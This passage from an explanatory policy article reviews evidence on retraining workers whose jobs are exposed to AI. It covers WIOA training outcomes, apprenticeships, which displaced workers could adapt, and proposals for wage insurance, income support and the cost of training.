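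About 71% of apprentices had a positive index, compared with 59% of people who took ordinary occupational courses. Training designed for a particular employer did as well as apprenticeships. But apprentices' positive scores tended to be smaller, so their average index was slightly lower than that of people on occupational courses. In a matched comparison, apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar people who were not apprentices. This is encouraging, but employers choose their apprentices and employ them from the start. The apprentices were also about eight years younger than other participants, and matching did not remove all the differences in education and employment. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, so a large expansion would have to include many employers and workers unlike the current ones.

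### One career change, two scores

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure the same job change differently. If a customer service representative became a lorry driver, Hyman and colleagues would record a move out of work exposed to AI, and a gain if her pay grew more than that of the worker she was compared with. Jacobs and Canedy would also count her higher pay, but would probably mark her down for doing more routine manual work. She might be less exposed to language models but no less exposed to automation overall, since machines can now drive.

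The studies also describe different people. Hyman and colleagues estimate what training adds for those who get it, while most of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records got none. This could explain why the share of participants with a positive index fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023 while the estimated gains from training rose. For example, if trainees' pay rose by 5% in both years, while other people's pay rose by 4% in 2020 and fell by 4% in 2023, the benefit of training would grow from one percentage point to nine, even though most participants would be worse off.

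The two matched comparisons are harder to reconcile, because one finds a large benefit from training and the other finds none. In Jacobs and Canedy's index, more routine work may have cancelled out higher pay, but they report the matched result only for the whole index, so this can't be checked. Their comparison group was also a poorer match, because they often had to match several trainees to the same person. Hyman and colleagues' estimate is therefore better evidence about pay, although it is probably too high.

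Neither study can show how well people retrain after losing a job to AI, because neither identifies why anyone became unemployed. The timing suggests that AI was seldom the reason. Trainees from exposed jobs spent about 15 months in the system, so someone who left at the end of 2023 had typically entered in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Many in the sample were cashiers and clerks who had lost work for ordinary reasons while other employers still needed people for those jobs.

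If AI eliminated those jobs, trainees would have to compete with many former colleagues for work elsewhere. The workers they are compared with could no longer go back to their old occupations either, so training might look more effective even if trainees were doing worse than before. The records also include few well-paid professionals, who are now among the people most exposed to AI. Hyman and colleagues say future research should examine white-collar workers and people who train on the job.

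### Which exposed workers could cope

Exposure to AI alone does not show which workers would suffer most from losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how easily workers could adapt in 300 occupations that cover 92% of the American workforce. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with an above-median capacity to adapt. But 3.3 million people, or 2.5% of the workforce studied, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical, administrative support and assistant jobs.

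In an earlier draft, Manning and Aguirre explain the four parts of their measure: savings, age, the number of jobs nearby, and how well a worker's skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones. They cite evidence for each. For example, displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44. Displaced workers also lost 1% to 4% less in earnings when ten percentage points more of their skills were transferable.

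Savings help people bear a loss more than avoid it. They let people search for longer, but most studies find little effect on pay in the next job. A professional with savings may therefore score well and still take a large pay cut. One study cited in the draft found that displacement reduced graduates' wages by 20%, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, though Swedish research found smaller losses among the better educated.

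The number of vulnerable workers is also uncertain. The January 2026 draft put it at 6.1 million, nearly twice the later figure. Because the measure describes whole occupations, it misses individuals such as a young programmer with debts and no savings. Still, both the measure and the retraining records suggest that clerical workers deserve particular attention. Many customer service representatives in those records moved into physical jobs, which a 58-year-old secretary might be unable to do.

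### Income support or training

Several recent American proposals would give displaced workers money as well as training, or instead of it. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* recommends insuring workers against disruption caused by AI and estimates the cost. *Resilient by Design* proposes two kinds of support because nobody knows how severe the disruption will be. If unemployment rises only briefly, "AI Adjustment Insurance" would provide longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI makes jobs permanently scarce, the emphasis would shift to a guaranteed income.

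That division makes sense, because retraining can help only if employers have jobs to fill. Even when they do, results for older workers displaced by trade suggest that wage insurance may suit people late in their careers better than a course.

Existing unemployment insurance would leave gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that claimants must be looking for work and have earned enough over a period of generally 12 months. Many eligible people receive nothing, and for those who do get benefits, the payments may be too small and end too soon for a lasting change in the labour market. Young people who cannot find a first job would not qualify for unemployment insurance, because they have no earnings record, or for wage insurance, because they have no previous wage. So far, young people are the group with the clearest fall in employment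 in exposed occupations.

Jacobs and Canedy still see a role for training, and recommend more apprenticeships and employer partnerships, with experiments to measure their effects. They also suggest using AI to help people choose among more than 75,000 approved programmes, and considering cash for people whom training is unlikely to help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* likewise favours targeted, adaptable measures over sweeping intervention, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

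Even targeted training would need more money. WIOA spends $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers, or $2,500 each, while the average programme in the randomised trials cost about $13,000 per person. If a tenth of the 3.3 million most vulnerable workers lost their jobs in one year, training those 330,000 people alone would cost $4.3 billion at $13,000 each.

If benefits were reserved for people displaced by AI, administrators would have to establish why each job disappeared, as they do under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and this would cause delays. Opening the benefits to everyone who loses a long-held job would avoid those delays, but it would cost more and cover many losses unrelated to AI.
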